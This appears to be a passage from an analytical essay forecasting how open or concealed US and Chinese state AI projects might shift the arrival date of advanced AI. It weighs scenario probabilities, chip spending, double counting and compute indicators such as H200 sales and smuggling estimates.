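A forecaster who does not know which scenario will happen can give each one a probability and multiply the scenario's effect by that probability. The probabilities below are invented. Any programme that stays behind the public leaders counts as zero, because it does not change the date of the first arrival.

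| What happens before advanced AI arrives | Probability | Effect on first arrival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large state project | 70% | None | 0 |
| Open US project | 20% | 6 months earlier | 1.2 months earlier |
| Concealed US project | 4% | None | 0 |
| Concealed Chinese project | 4% | None | 0 |
| Concealed project during a two-year public pause | 2% | 24 months later | 0.5 months later |
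| Total | 100% | | 0.7 months earlier |

The average shift is about three weeks, but no scenario produces a shift of that size. A 20% chance of a shift of about six months is a more useful summary. In the last scenario, the pause causes the delay. The concealed programme would cut that delay from 24 months to about 15 at the top of the range in the earlier table. A forecast that already allows for a pause should not add the delay again.

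A project that starts in 2029 cannot bring forward something that would have arrived in 2028, so the probability in each row should be the chance that the project is running early enough to make a difference.

The most common way to overestimate the effect is to count spending that the trend already includes. In 2024, Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness extended private trends to project about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028, with the largest clusters growing from 1 million to 10 million H100-equivalents. A timeline based on those figures already includes spending that takes up a far larger share of the economy than Apollo did.

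Suppose private companies would spend $1 trillion in 2027 and a government adds $244 billion. If $150 billion of that buys chips that companies would have bought anyway, the real addition is $94 billion, or 9%. At g = 4, that brings purchases forward by about three weeks. Even if all $244 billion were new, it would bring each year's purchases forward by only about eight weeks.

Adding the gain from pooling chips to an existing forecast can also lead to double counting. Dean forecasts that the leading company's computing power will grow 40-fold between early 2025 and the end of 2027, about tenfold from growth in the world's stock and fourfold from taking a larger share of it. Adding Berg and Ho's four- to fivefold gain from consolidation would count many of the same chips twice.

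### Signs that should move the estimate

Some of the inputs are visible enough to check every few months:

| Sign | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The leading companies' computing power grows 2x to 3x a year instead of 4x | g falls, so the same advantage in chips buys more time |
| One company uses a fifth of the world's AI chips | Pooling every American chip gives k of at most about 3.6 |
| Washington merges laboratories or gives one project priority for chips | An open US project becomes more likely |
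| The United States lets China buy three million H200 chips | The highest possible k for a Chinese project rises from about 0.7 to 1.1 |
| DeepSeek drops its share sale, or leading Chinese researchers move to one site | Pooling in China becomes more likely |
| A company with far fewer chips stays ahead for a year | The formula deserves less weight |
| Public laboratories agree to a long pause | A concealed project has time to catch up |

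The Council on Foreign Relations says the H200 sales could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres. Known Chinese sites are growing slowly. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger data centre will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, about 2% of what the leading company would have at the end of 2026. Much faster growth there would suggest Beijing had begun to concentrate its chips.

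Chinese companies may also get more out of the chips they have. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which joins up to 8,192 chips into one system. This helps with very large training runs but does not increase the number of chips.

Reports of smuggling should usually move the estimate less. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 H100-equivalents at $40,000 each, or roughly 1% of the leader's total at the end of 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's whole domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.
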